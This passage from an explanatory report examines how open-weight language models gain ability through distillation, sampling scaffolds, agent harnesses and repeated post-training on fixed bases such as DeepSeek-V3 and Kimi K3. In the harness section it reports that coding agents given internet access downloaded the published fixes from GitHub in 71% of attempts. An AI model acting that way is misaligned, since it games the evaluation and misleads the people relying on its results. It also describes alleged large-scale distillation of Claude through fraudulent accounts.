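The $14 for s1 covers only the final fine-tuning run. It excludes the cost of the base model, which Alibaba had pretrained on about 18 trillion tokens and then post-trained to follow instructions. By the same rule of thumb, the pretraining would take roughly 2.5 million GPU-hours, or 350,000 times as many as the fine-tuning. The $14 also excludes what Google paid to develop the teacher model, and the work of collecting 59,000 problems and determining which thousand to keep.

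A developer working on a fixed base can fairly omit the cost of pretraining, because someone has already released the pretrained model. The developer can also omit the cost of the teacher if a suitable one exists. DeepSeek puts the cost of post-training R1 at $294,000, of which only $10,000 went to making the fine-tuning data. Copying R1's ability into another model is therefore cheap, but producing an ability that no available teacher has would cost the full $294,000, and probably much more, because R1's successors are harder to improve on.

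### Can a student pass its teacher?

Early attempts to imitate stronger models at low cost had poor results. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models of up to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters judged the models' answers to be about as good as ChatGPT's, but more specific tests showed that the models had closed little or none of the gap on tasks their training examples did not cover. They had learned ChatGPT's confident style but not its knowledge. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that open developers should concentrate on building better base models.

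The models distilled from R1 show that this conclusion was too broad. A reasoning trace includes the steps that a chat answer leaves out, and a small model can learn to carry them out. The warning about tasks not covered by the training examples has held up better, as the smallest distilled model's science score suggests.

A student model can outperform its teacher if it isn't trained to copy the teacher exactly, and developers rarely aim for an exact copy. If a teacher solves a problem in seven attempts out of ten, the developer can discard the three failures and train the student only on the correct solutions. DeepSeek did this while building R1. It fine-tuned the original base model on an intermediate model's correct solutions to reasoning problems, along with other data. The new model scored 78.1% on the AIME, compared with 74.0% for the intermediate model. It also led by three points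 on a Chinese olympiad and by one on LiveCodeBench, but trailed by half a point on MATH-500. These gains are small, and the other data may have contributed to them.

Reinforcement learning after distillation has raised some models above their teachers. In *Skywork Open Reasoner 1*, He, Liu and colleagues (2025) started from DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, which had been distilled from R1. Their model scored 82.2% on the 2024 AIME and 73.3% on the 2025 exam, while R1, with about twenty times as many parameters, scored 79.8% and 70.0%. The smaller model remained slightly behind R1 at programming. In Tang and colleagues' trillion-parameter run, the second-stage model also beat the first-stage model from which it had learned.

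A student can also combine the skills of several teachers. Xiaomi trains separate specialists by reinforcement learning and distils them into one MiMo model. If one specialist scored 90% in mathematics and 50% in coding, and another scored the reverse, each would average 70%. A student that scored 85% in both would have a higher average than either specialist, though it would not be the best at either subject.

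In self-distillation, the same model acts as both student and teacher, but only the teacher sees a correct solution. This gives the student feedback on every token, though it requires correct solutions to begin with. *Unmasking On-Policy Distillation* found that a separate teacher model was better than self-distillation only for the larger of its students. For a student with 1.7 billion parameters, showing the teacher a summary of the solution instead of the full working nearly doubled how well the teacher's grades pointed towards success. For a student with 0.6 billion, the summary was slightly worse, because that model needed every step.

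Smaller models do not always benefit as much from distillation as they would from their own post-training. *Reference-Free Post-Training of Open Large Language Models for Multilingual Machine Translation* (2026) describes an attempt to distill the gains of a 12-billion-parameter translation model into smaller ones. The students came close to the existing MiLMMT-46 translation models of the same sizes but did not consistently match them.

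### Closed teachers and the distillation allegations

Closed models have been attractive teachers because they are often the strongest available, but their developers try to prevent this use. OpenAI and Anthropic generally forbid customers to train competing models on their outputs. Closed developers also tend to show users only a summary of the reasoning trace, which leaves out many of the steps a student model would need. *s1* initially used traces from Google's model, but its team later replaced them with R1's and did at least as well.

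In February 2026, OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American laboratories, according to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*. OpenAI added that Chinese developers had moved beyond collecting reasoning traces to larger pipelines that generate data, clean it and train on preferences. Later that month, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China. It made much larger claims in its September 2026 threat report, which Infobae summarises in *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026).

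| Developer | Exchanges alleged in February | Exchanges alleged in September |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | none | over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | over 23 million, May to July |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | no total in Infobae's summary |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million, in 14 days of July |
| Zhipu | none | over 3.4 million, June to July |

In its September report, Anthropic also accuses Xiaomi and SenseTime. It alleges that some of the traffic was requests from Moonshot's and DeepSeek's own customers, which the two companies passed to Claude without telling the customers. Anthropic says SenseTime trained on Claude transcripts it had bought from data vendors, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data*.

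These totals are a poor measure of how much the developers gained. One coding task can involve dozens of exchanges, and Anthropic says DeepSeek's earlier activity included asking Claude to grade answers, which would support reinforcement learning rather than imitation. A small total also doesn't prove that the effect was small. DeepSeek's alleged 150,000 exchanges are fewer than a fifth of the number of examples used to train R1's distilled models, but 150 times as many as s1 needed.

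The accused companies have said little in public. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not replied to the February claims when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. Alibaba had not answered a request for comment from the state-run Global Times when it published *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). That article quotes Tian Feng, formerly of SenseTime's research institute, who called the charges an attempt to hold back China's progress and described distillation as a common industry technique. The Chinese government has also rejected the allegations, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026). Critics also point out that American developers trained on other people's work without permission, which is relevant to whether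 the complaint is fair but not to whether the distillation happened. Anthropic paid $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors (Fortune, 2026).

Outsiders can't check most of Anthropic's evidence, which consists of its own account records, network addresses and request data, although it says other companies corroborated some of it. In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI issued an advisory that made similar accusations against six Chinese developers and described distillation as the core of their strategy. The advisory is a second official source, but its chronology is odd. The agencies say DeepSeek used GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, among other models, to train R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025. R1 came out in January 2025 and GPT-5 in August, so GPT-5 can't have contributed to the original R1. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, but even then the dates don't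 fit, because GPT-5 came out after mid-2025.

V3-Base may have learned indirectly from OpenAI's models. DeepSeek says it trained V3-Base only on web pages and e-books, but that some of these pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. It says it did not deliberately add such text in the final stage of pretraining. These answers could have given R1-Zero a better starting point, but they can't explain the whole result, because R1-Zero then improved through rewards for correct answers, and other developers have obtained large gains in the same way.

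Several Chinese developers therefore probably collected Claude's outputs on a large scale, but it is much less clear how much this improved their models. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the disclosures by the agencies and Anthropic do not measure the role of distillation in China's wider AI sector. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026) suggests that Kimi K3's weakness in mathematics and cybersecurity, compared with its strong results elsewhere, may be a sign of distillation, but uneven training of any kind could produce the same pattern. A proper test would compare versions of the same base model trained with and without Claude's outputs, and no such comparison is public.

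### What open teachers could supply

An open teacher has practical advantages over a closed one. Anyone who can run it can see its complete reasoning and token probabilities, so they can use all three procedures, and its developer can't withdraw copies already downloaded. DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT License, which places almost no restrictions on use. Borrowing between American and Chinese developers also goes in both directions. According to Tom's Hardware, the South China Morning Post reported that the American company Thinking Machines Lab used Kimi K2.5, an open model from China's Moonshot, to generate some of the early training data for its Inkling model.

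If closed models stopped improving but stayed on sale, they would remain useful teachers until open models caught up. Raschka estimates that the best open model is only about three months behind, so this source of progress might not last long. Developers could then use open teachers to bring smaller and weaker models closer to the best open one, and could merge specialists into a single model. This would give many users better models, even if the best model did not improve.

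The best open model would have to learn from an improved version of itself. One way to create that version is to use more computing power on each answer. R1 scores 79.8% on the 2024 AIME with one attempt and 86.7% when it takes the most common of 64 answers. A developer could fine-tune it on the solutions that led to those most common answers, so that it reached them more often on the first attempt. But even with 64 attempts at each problem, R1 solves only 90.0% of them. For the rest, there would be no correct solution to copy, so the developer would need more attempts, easier practice problems or help from outside the model.

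## Scaffolds and extra sampling with unchanged weights

The strictest test of what a released model can do is to keep its weights fixed and change only its scaffold, the software around it. Any improvement then comes from abilities the model already has or from information the scaffold adds.

### Producing a correct answer and picking it out

The simplest scaffold is to ask the model the same question many times. If a program can check the answers, the user keeps the first one that passes. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky et al., 2024) tested this with DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, an open-weight model, on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real software bugs from GitHub. The model fixed 15.9% of the bugs with one attempt per bug and 56% with 250. The best system at the time, which combined two closed models, fixed 43% with one attempt.

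Coverage usually rises steadily, but each further gain takes many more attempts. Brown and colleagues describe coverage c after k attempts as

c ≈ exp(a·k^b)

where a and b are constants fitted to each model and task. A curve through the two scores above has a = −1.84 and b = −0.21. It predicts 27% for five attempts, close to the measured 29.6%, and about 70% for 2,500. Some problems stay out of reach. The Pythia models, a family of small open models, solved no problems from a programming-contest set in 10,000 attempts each, perhaps because they had seen little code in pretraining.

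Without a checker, the user also has to recognise the right answer. Brown and colleagues gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct 128 competition mathematics problems and tried to pick out its correct answers by majority vote and with a reward model, a separate network that scores solutions. Going from 100 to 10,000 attempts per problem raised the share of problems with at least one correct answer from 82.9% to 98.4%, or 126 problems. The share for which the selection method that improved most picked a correct answer rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%, or 53 problems. That method chose a wrong answer for the other 73 problems the model had solved at least once.

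Sampling more attempts doesn't help a vote when the model's most common answer is wrong. If a model gives the correct answer 10% of the time and one particular wrong answer 30% of the time, a hundred attempts will almost certainly include the correct answer, but a vote will nearly always choose the wrong one. Voting works better for a model that is usually right. On the 2024 AIME, a vote over 64 attempts gave R1 about two-thirds of the gain that a perfect checker would have given.

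The coverage figures probably include many lucky guesses. Pythia-160M, which has one-fiftieth as many parameters as the Llama model, solved 0.27% of the mathematics problems on the first attempt but 57% within 10,000 attempts. Brown and colleagues read 105 of the Llama model's correct solutions and found valid reasoning in over 90%, but those solutions were to easier, grade-school problems.

Automatic checkers are sometimes wrong too. For 11.3% of the SWE-bench Lite problems, the tests gave inconsistent results when run repeatedly on the same solution. In the programming-contest set, 35 of 122 problems had tests that rejected solutions known to be correct. The 56% score also relied on the benchmark's own tests to identify successful fixes. A programmer with a new bug would usually have to write such tests first.

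Other scaffolds search through partial solutions instead of restarting each time. In the Game of 24, the player uses arithmetic to combine four numbers into 24. Given 4, 9, 10 and 13, a search program can have the model propose several first steps, rate how promising the remaining numbers are after each, and continue only from the best. One good first step is 10 − 4 = 6, which leaves 6, 9 and 13, because (13 − 9) × 6 = 24. Davidson and colleagues estimate that this kind of search uses about 100 times as much computing power as having the model write a single solution.

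### Cost per solved problem

A cheap model given several attempts can outperform a more expensive model given one. The table below uses the 2024 prices that Brown and colleagues paid for bug fixing. The totals for one and 250 DeepSeek attempts assume the same price per attempt as for five.

| Model | Attempts per problem | Problems solved | Total cost | Cost per solved problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
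| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct | 1 | 15.9% | $2 | $0.05 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct | 5 | 29.6% | $11 | $0.12 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct | 250 | 56% | $540 | $3.21 |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 24.0% | $39 | $0.54 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1 | 26.7% | $51 | $0.64 |

Five attempts with the DeepSeek model solved more problems than one attempt with either closed model, at less than a third of the cost. Increasing the attempts from five to 250 solved about 79 more problems, at roughly $6.70 per additional problem. That is over ten times Claude's cost per solved problem. A user could save money by stopping at the first success, but would still spend about $240 on the 44% of problems the model never solved.

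### Power sampling

If reinforcement learning mainly makes a base model's most likely solutions more likely, a sampling program might do the same without training. Karan and Du (2025) tested this in *Reasoning with Sampling*. They sample each response x in proportion to p(x)^α, where p(x) is the probability that the base model writes x and α is 4. A response twice as likely as another then becomes 16 times as likely.

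Lowering the sampling temperature also favours likely text, but one token at a time. Suppose one opening leads to a single solution with a probability of 40%, and another leads to three solutions with 20% each. At the corresponding low temperature, the model would choose the first opening only 16% of the time, because the second is more likely overall, at 60%. Power sampling would choose the first opening 84% of the time, because it leads to the most likely complete solution.

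Sampling from p(x)^α directly would require adding up the probabilities of every possible response. Karan and Du use the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm to avoid this. The model writes a block of 192 tokens. The program then picks a random position in the response so far, and the model rewrites everything after it. The program replaces the old version x with the new version x′ with probability

min{1, [p(x′)^α·q(x | x′)] / [p(x)^α·q(x′ | x)]}

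where q(x′ | x) is the chance of proposing x′ when the current version is x. Only the ratio matters, so the unknown total cancels out. After ten such proposals, the model writes the next block.

| Model and test | Ordinary sampling | Low temperature | Power sampling | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH-500 | 49.6% | 69.0% | 74.8% | 78.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval | 32.9% | 51.2% | 57.3% | 53.7% |
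| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-500 | 49.8% | 62.8% | 70.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HumanEval | 32.9% | 52.4% | 62.2% | 56.1% |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, HumanEval | 21.3% | 58.5% | 73.2% | 13.4% |

On MATH-500, power sampling gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B 87% of the gain from GRPO, but lowering the temperature alone gave 67% of it. On HumanEval, the Qwen models did better with power sampling than with GRPO, probably because the GRPO training had covered only mathematics. Power sampling's 60-point lead over GRPO on the Phi model means little, since training had made that model worse. GRPO is also a weak baseline on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, whose score rises by 21 points when it is trained with random rewards. These results show that sampling can nearly match a short training run on an easy test, but R1-Zero achieved far more than that.

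Power sampling preserved variety. On MATH-500, its pass@k was higher than GRPO's for every k above 1 and matched the base model's at the largest k. With N proposals per block, T tokens per response and B tokens per block, it generates about N·T/(4B) times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. For the average MATH-500 response, that is 10·679/(4·192), or 8.84. The multiplier grows with response length, so at the same settings an 8,000-token solution would need about 104 times as many tokens. Karan and Du point out that power sampling uses an amount of compute comparable to one pass of GRPO training over a similar number of problems. But it needs the extra compute for every answer, while training is done only once.

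Faster versions have followed. *Power-SMC* (2026) reports similar accuracy at 7 to 40 times the speed. *Sample Where You Struggle* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) saves computing power by rewriting mainly near points where the model's predictions were uncertain.

Making power sampling faster does not help if the most likely solution is wrong. Zhang and colleagues, who also tested forced openings on the AIME, applied the original method to Qwen3-4B-Base. On 90 problems from 2022 to 2024, it scored 10.0%, the same as ordinary sampling. On the 2025 exam, it scored 13.8%, compared with 9.6% for ordinary sampling, but choosing the most likely token each time did about as well. Over all 120 problems, power sampling averaged about 11%, while reinforcement learning had reached 19.3%. Power sampling also nearly doubled the share of responses that ended in repetition, from 6.7% to 13.1%. This is expected,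 because the method favors high-probability text and repeated text is easy to predict.

### Expressing gains as training compute

Davidson and colleagues express such improvements as extra training compute, a measure they call compute-equivalent gain. If a model without the improvement would need training compute C′ to match the score of an improved model trained with compute C, the gain is C′/C. They assume that both models are trained as efficiently as possible.

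One example is chain-of-thought prompting, in which a few worked solutions in the prompt lead the model to write out its own reasoning. On grade-school mathematics, this improved the 62-billion-parameter version of Google's PaLM more than enlarging the model to 540 billion parameters did. Both versions were trained on the same amount of text, so the larger one used about 9 times as much training compute (540/62), and the gain from prompting was at least that large. The method needed no training but made responses up to ten times as long. A search scaffold for programming had a gain of more than 10 but used about 80 times as much compute per answer.

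These numbers are now mostly of historical interest. They come from models such as GPT-3 and PaLM. Davidson and colleagues found smaller gains from chain-of-thought prompting on somewhat newer models. Developers have since trained models to reason at length without being asked, so the same prompt can't provide another ninefold gain. The estimates for different methods also can't safely be multiplied together, because two methods may correct the same mistakes.

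In August 2025, Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* gave a newer estimate. The research group fitted a curve to the scores and pretraining compute of OpenAI's models. Using this curve, they calculated that GPT-4o would have needed about 9 times as much compute to match o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, on a graduate-level science test. Across several tests and pairs of models, including some from Anthropic, the estimates ranged from 1 to 100 times, with a central value of about 10.

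Most of these comparisons combine extra training with longer reasoning. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which can answer with or without extended reasoning, Epoch AI estimated that the two contributed about equally. If the total gain is tenfold, each would contribute about threefold, since the gains multiply. The estimate is rough because it assumes that the model was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with added reasoning training. Epoch AI had too few data points to fit reliable curves for Qwen or DeepSeek, so its figures can't be applied directly to open models.

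### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

A harness, another name for a scaffold, can change a score greatly even without repeated attempts. ARC-AGI-3 tests models on unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, so they have to discover the rules and the goal. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how ARC Prize, the benchmark's developer, tested OpenAI's closed model GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses in September 2026. The Standard harness lets the model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between calls and condenses long conversations.

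| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

Astra's best scores were 62.7% and 99.9%. It scored higher with the Provider Adapter at no reasoning effort than with the Standard harness at maximum effort. Where both harnesses solved the same game at the same effort setting, the Provider Adapter used 49% fewer tokens.

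The two features also tripled the score of an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Many reports nevertheless compared Astra's 99.9% with the older model's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. TNW admits in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own launch coverage made this mistake. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement over 7.8%.

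Astra's results show that losing working memory between calls can hide much of a model's ability. Outside developers can avoid this loss with an open-weight model because they can see and store all its reasoning. Astra is closed, however, so its results don't show how much an open base model would gain. The gain might be much smaller, because OpenAI designed the context features for its own models and an open model may make poorer use of the stored reasoning.

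### Harness tests on open-weight models

In *Beyond the Model*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared harnesses on the open-weight model DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The simplest, mini-SWE-agent, lets the model run commands and see the results. OpenCode and Claude Code add features such as file-editing tools, planning and helper agents. On ProgramBench, in which the model must recreate a whole program, DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 45.1% with mini-SWE-agent, 52.5% with OpenCode and 52.8% with Claude Code. On 300 bug-fixing problems from SWE-bench Pro, it scored 33.7% with mini-SWE-agent and 34.3% with OpenCode, a difference of about two problems.

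Hu and colleagues added the features to the simple harness one at a time to see which mattered. On ProgramBench, file tools raised the score by 3.5 points and specialised helper agents raised it by 4.5. Condensing the history lowered it by 3.9, probably because the model lost details it needed later. Astra's harness, which succeeded on a different task, has a similar feature.

Small differences between harnesses can also be due to chance. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) tested seven models with three harnesses and repeated many of the runs unchanged. On the 45 hardest bugs in SWE-bench Verified, switching harnesses typically changed the outcome for 13% of them, and so did rerunning the same harness. The table shows success rates on 445 other bugs, with two figures where a test was repeated.

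| Model | mini-SWE-agent | OpenCode | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 82.7%, 80.9% | 82.9%, 84.3% | 82.7%, 84.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 79.3% | 70.1% | 78.2% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 71.5%, 70.3% | 66.6% | 69.7% |

No harness was consistently best. OpenCode did much worse with Qwen3.8-27B, apparently because it did not continue responses that hit the output limit. But with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, it beat mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the 45 hardest bugs. The choice of harness changed the cost by less than 10% for some models and by a factor of three to four for another.

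*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites larger differences, of up to 15 points, for the open-weight Kimi K2 Thinking on SWE-bench Verified. Some large gaps come from technical faults. Liu and Han cite a study in which one harness scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a complete one. Tools can also inflate a score. When Liu and Han's agents had internet access, they downloaded the published fix from GitHub in 71% of the DeepSeek and Qwen attempts, so the researchers discarded those runs.

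Scaffolds still help with fixing bugs, even though the three harnesses scored similarly. All three let the model run commands and see the results. Without that, it could not inspect or test the code. Once a model has these basic tools, further work on the scaffold seems to add little on ordinary bugs and somewhat more on large, open-ended projects.

### When models learn to do the scaffold's work

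Scaffold gains often shrink as models improve. On SWE-bench Verified, a more elaborate harness called OpenHands beat mini-SWE-agent by 13.6 points with Claude 3.7 Sonnet but by only 5.5 with Claude 4 Sonnet. *Harness-Bench* (2026) found that models with higher average scores tended to vary less across harnesses (a correlation of −0.73). This is probably partly because developers now train models to use tools and check their own work, sometimes inside a particular harness, as the coding company Cursor does. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* summarises a 2025 forecast that teams of agents coordinated by prompts will give way to agents trained to work together. Stronger models also make fewer mistakes for a scaffold to correct. The trend isn't universal. In Hu and colleagues' tests on ProgramBench, only the newest models consistently benefited from OpenCode.

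Gai, Block and Risteski (2026), in *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations*, tested whether fine-tuning a model can replace a scaffold. Their scaffold called Qwen3-1.7B 85 times per competition mathematics problem, to write several solutions and then combine them in stages, and reached 43.6% accuracy. They then fine-tuned the same model on records of this process to do it all in one response, but accuracy levelled off near 36%. Adjusting more weights during fine-tuning added only 2.2 points, but training a 4-billion-parameter model on the records closed the gap.

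Gai and colleagues also give a theoretical reason for the gap. Even if each call to a model can determine only whether two towns on a map share a road, a scaffold can find out whether a route connects two distant towns by calling the model repeatedly and keeping a list of the towns it has reached. Their proof shows that, if a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is true, a model with a fixed number of layers and only very short written reasoning can't do this for every map. The proof doesn't cover models that reason at length. In their arithmetic experiments, a model trained to write enough intermediate steps matched and then exceeded one with a search scaffold. A developer who can't enlarge the base model may therefore be able to replace some scaffolds with longer reasoning, though the model still has to generate the extra tokens.

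Some scaffolds contain knowledge that the model lacks. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), a strong model studied tasks about what characters know and believe, then wrote a scaffold for a weaker model. The weaker model's score rose from 0.489 to 0.912 without any change to its weights. This resembles distillation, since the method comes from a model that understands the task better. If no stronger model is available, people must devise the scaffold themselves or have the model find improvements by trial and error.

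## Successive releases built on one base model

Developers often release several models built on the same base and spend more on post-training each time. If the base stays the same, any improvement must come from what the developer did afterwards. These releases are therefore natural experiments on far larger models than most academic groups can train. However, the developer usually changes several things at once, so the effect of each change is hard to isolate.

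### Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro

Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026 and K3.1 Pro 99 days later. On its Kimi site, Moonshot describes K3.1 Pro as a version of K3 post-trained with substantially more compute. The additional compute went to reinforcement learning on hundreds of kinds of tasks at once. Both models have 2.8 trillion parameters, about 104 billion of them active for each token.

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently, ran the same benchmarks on both. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, reports these results:

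| Test | Subject | K3 | K3.1 Pro | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Tasks on a computer's command line | 13% | 67% | +54 |
| CyberGym-E2E-AA | Software security | 58% | 95% | +37 |
| AutomationBench-AA | Tasks in business software | 58% | 73% | +15 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Very hard questions in many subjects | 47% | 52% | +5 |
| CritPt | Research-level physics | 23% | 25% | +2 |
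| SciCode | Scientific programming | 59% | 61% | +2 |
| Intelligence Index | Weighted average of ten benchmarks | 44 | 55 | +11 |

The largest gains were on tasks that require a long series of actions. K3.1 Pro also gained 312 points on GDPval-AA, which rates models on office work using the Elo system from chess. On the standard Elo scale, a lead of that size means winning about 86% of direct comparisons. Gains on difficult questions in science and other academic subjects were much smaller.

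Nearly half of the 11-point rise in the index came from one test, Terminal-Bench. Artificial Analysis gives that test 10% of the weight, so its 54-point increase added about 5.4 points to the index. If Terminal-Bench had improved only as much as SciCode, the index would have risen by about 6 points.

Moonshot's own test of long coding projects shows a more modest improvement, from 55.95% to 61.2%. Results from real users also point to a smaller gain. Agent Arena, a public ranking of AI agents, is based on signs of success or failure in users' sessions, such as praise, complaints, corrections and failed commands, which are used to estimate how each model compares with the average. According to the Chinese news site IT之家, K3 was 0.9% better than average and K3.1 Pro was 5.1% better, based on more than 17,500 sessions.

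K3.1 Pro ranked fourth on the Intelligence Index but 13th in Agent Arena, where it was first among open-weight models. The two rankings may count different versions of each model, so the difference is only weak evidence that the benchmarks overstate K3.1 Pro's ability. The Arena result shows that users noticed an improvement, so Moonshot probably did not just train the model to pass tests.

### Why the Terminal-Bench score rose so far

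More than half of K3.1 Pro's 54-point gain on Terminal-Bench 4.0 may come from fixing an unusual weakness in K3. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* gives K3 only 12.6% on that version but 85.0% on version 2.1, so the model was not generally bad at command-line work. Other open-weight models did much better on version 4.0 in Moonshot's comparison, where GLM-5.3 scored 41.8% and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash 42.3%. If K3 had scored 42%, K3.1 Pro's gain would have been 25 points.

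The Agent Arena results suggest that this weakness was unreliable commands, which make any long task on the command line difficult. K3 was 4.5% worse than the average model on command reliability, while K3.1 Pro was 7.9% better. This 12.4-point change is about three times the change in the overall rating.

Because errors compound over long tasks, reliability at each step need not have improved much. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that K3 took an average of 83 turns per task on another agent test. If a Terminal-Bench task takes 83 independent steps and the model cannot repair mistakes, it would need to get 97.5% of steps right to complete 12.6% of tasks, and 99.5% to complete 67%. Reducing errors from one step in 40 to one in 200 would therefore explain the whole increase. Real agents recover from some mistakes, so this is only an illustration.

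Time limits are a less likely explanation. K3 may have run out of time on some tasks in Terminal-Bench 4.0, which Moonshot describes as resource-constrained, because it was very slow on that other test, at 56 minutes per task. But K3.1 Pro writes 14% more tokens than K3, according to kv.by's *Moonshot AI выпустила ИИ-модель Kimi K3.1 Pro*, so it did not become faster by writing less. Speed also seems to matter little for K3.1 Pro, since Artificial Analysis' *Kimi* gives the same index score to a high-speed version that finishes tasks in less than half the time.

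Moonshot may also have trained K3.1 Pro on tasks that closely resemble the benchmark. Terminal-Bench has no private test set, and Artificial Analysis added version 4.0 to its index in September, between the two Kimi releases. Specialised training could also explain why K3.1 Pro's results are uneven. In Moonshot's comparison, it beats GPT-6 Astra by 65.7% to 58.2% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, but loses by 38.1% to 68.1% on a version with scientific tasks. It also scores 31.5% on ProgramBench, compared with Astra's 50.0%.

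Practice on similar tasks can't explain everything, though, because K3.1 Pro also gained 15 points on AutomationBench-AA, which has a private test set. K3 scored only 8.1% on the scientific version of Terminal-Bench in Artificial Analysis's tests, so K3.1 Pro probably improved considerably there too, although the two scores come from different testers. The most likely explanation is that Moonshot made the model much more reliable at running commands, and that a test of long tasks with strict pass-or-fail grading magnified the effect. Logs of both models' failed attempts would show how many failures came from bad commands and how many from running out of time.

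This explanation also fits the small gain on Moonshot's own coding test. K3 already scored 55.95% there, so it evidently had no comparable weakness to fix.

### Changes to the attention layers

K3.1 Pro may not have exactly the same network as K3. A language model uses attention to draw on earlier parts of a text. Full attention compares each new token with every earlier one, which takes a lot of computation in long texts. Linear attention keeps a running summary of fixed size, while sparse attention uses only a selection of earlier tokens.

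K3 has 93 layers, of which 69 use linear attention and 24 use full attention, according to *Kimi K3*, a guide from the developers of SGLang, a program for running such models. Moonshot probably replaced some of the full-attention layers with sparse ones in K3.1 Pro. IT之家 reports this change and says it was meant to reduce the computation needed for long texts. vLLM, another program for running models, also lists sparse attention among the features it handles for K3.1 Pro. kv.by says that Moonshot kept the old architecture, but the details it gives are the parameter counts and context length, which could stay the same after such a change.

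Sparse attention is unlikely to have produced K3.1 Pro's gains directly. In September 2025, DeepSeek released V3.2-Exp, a version of its V3.1-Terminus model with sparse attention, and trained the two models in the same way so that it could compare them. Techzine's *DeepSeek launches V3.2-Exp with breakthrough in sparse attention* reports that both scored 85.0 on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge, and that the rating on Codeforces programming problems rose only from 2,046 to 2,121. Sparse attention may have helped K3.1 Pro indirectly, because long attempts take less computation with it, which lets a developer do more reinforcement learning with the same computing power.

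The new kind of attention makes it less certain that K3.1 Pro is purely a product of post-training, because a model usually needs further training to adapt to such a change. If Moonshot used a few billion tokens for this, the base stayed much the same, but a trillion would amount to substantial continued pretraining, and the extra text might account for some of the gain in knowledge.

### DeepSeek-V3-Base and its successors

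DeepSeek built a longer series of releases on DeepSeek-V3-Base, which was also the starting point for R1-Zero. The table shows which releases added further next-token training.

| Release | Date | Main change | Further next-token training |
|---|---|---|---|
| V3 | December 2024 | Ordinary assistant | none |
| R1 | January 2025 | Training to reason at length | none |
| R1-0528 | May 2025 | More post-training | none |
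| V3.1 | August 2025 | Longer documents, optional reasoning | about 840 billion tokens |
| V3.2-Exp | September 2025 | Sparse attention | nearly 1 trillion tokens |
| V3.2 | December 2025 | More reinforcement learning | none beyond V3.2-Exp's |

The first three releases provide the cleanest comparison. V3 and R1 both came directly from V3-Base, and R1 scored about twice as high on the 2024 AIME. DeepSeek then did more post-training to produce R1-0528, and reported that it scored 87.5% on the 2025 AIME, up from 70.0% for R1. Post-training could therefore still add to this base after R1. However, the average response on that exam grew from about 12,000 tokens to 23,000, so part of the improvement came from using nearly twice as much computing per answer.

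From V3.1 onwards, DeepSeek no longer used the original V3-Base. It trained that model on another 840 billion tokens, about 6% of the 14.8 trillion used in the original pretraining. Most of this text extended the model's ability to handle long documents, but it may also have taught the model new facts and skills. Any gain of V3.1 over R1-0528 therefore combines the effects of continued pretraining and post-training.

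V3.2 is useful mainly as evidence of how much developers now spend on post-training. DeepSeek reported that post-training cost more than 10% as much as pretraining, whereas two years earlier Davidson and colleagues had found that under 1% was typical. At that level of spending, reusing a base model still saves a developer most of the cost of building a model, but small groups can no longer match the leading developers just by downloading the same weights.

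### The Kimi K2 series

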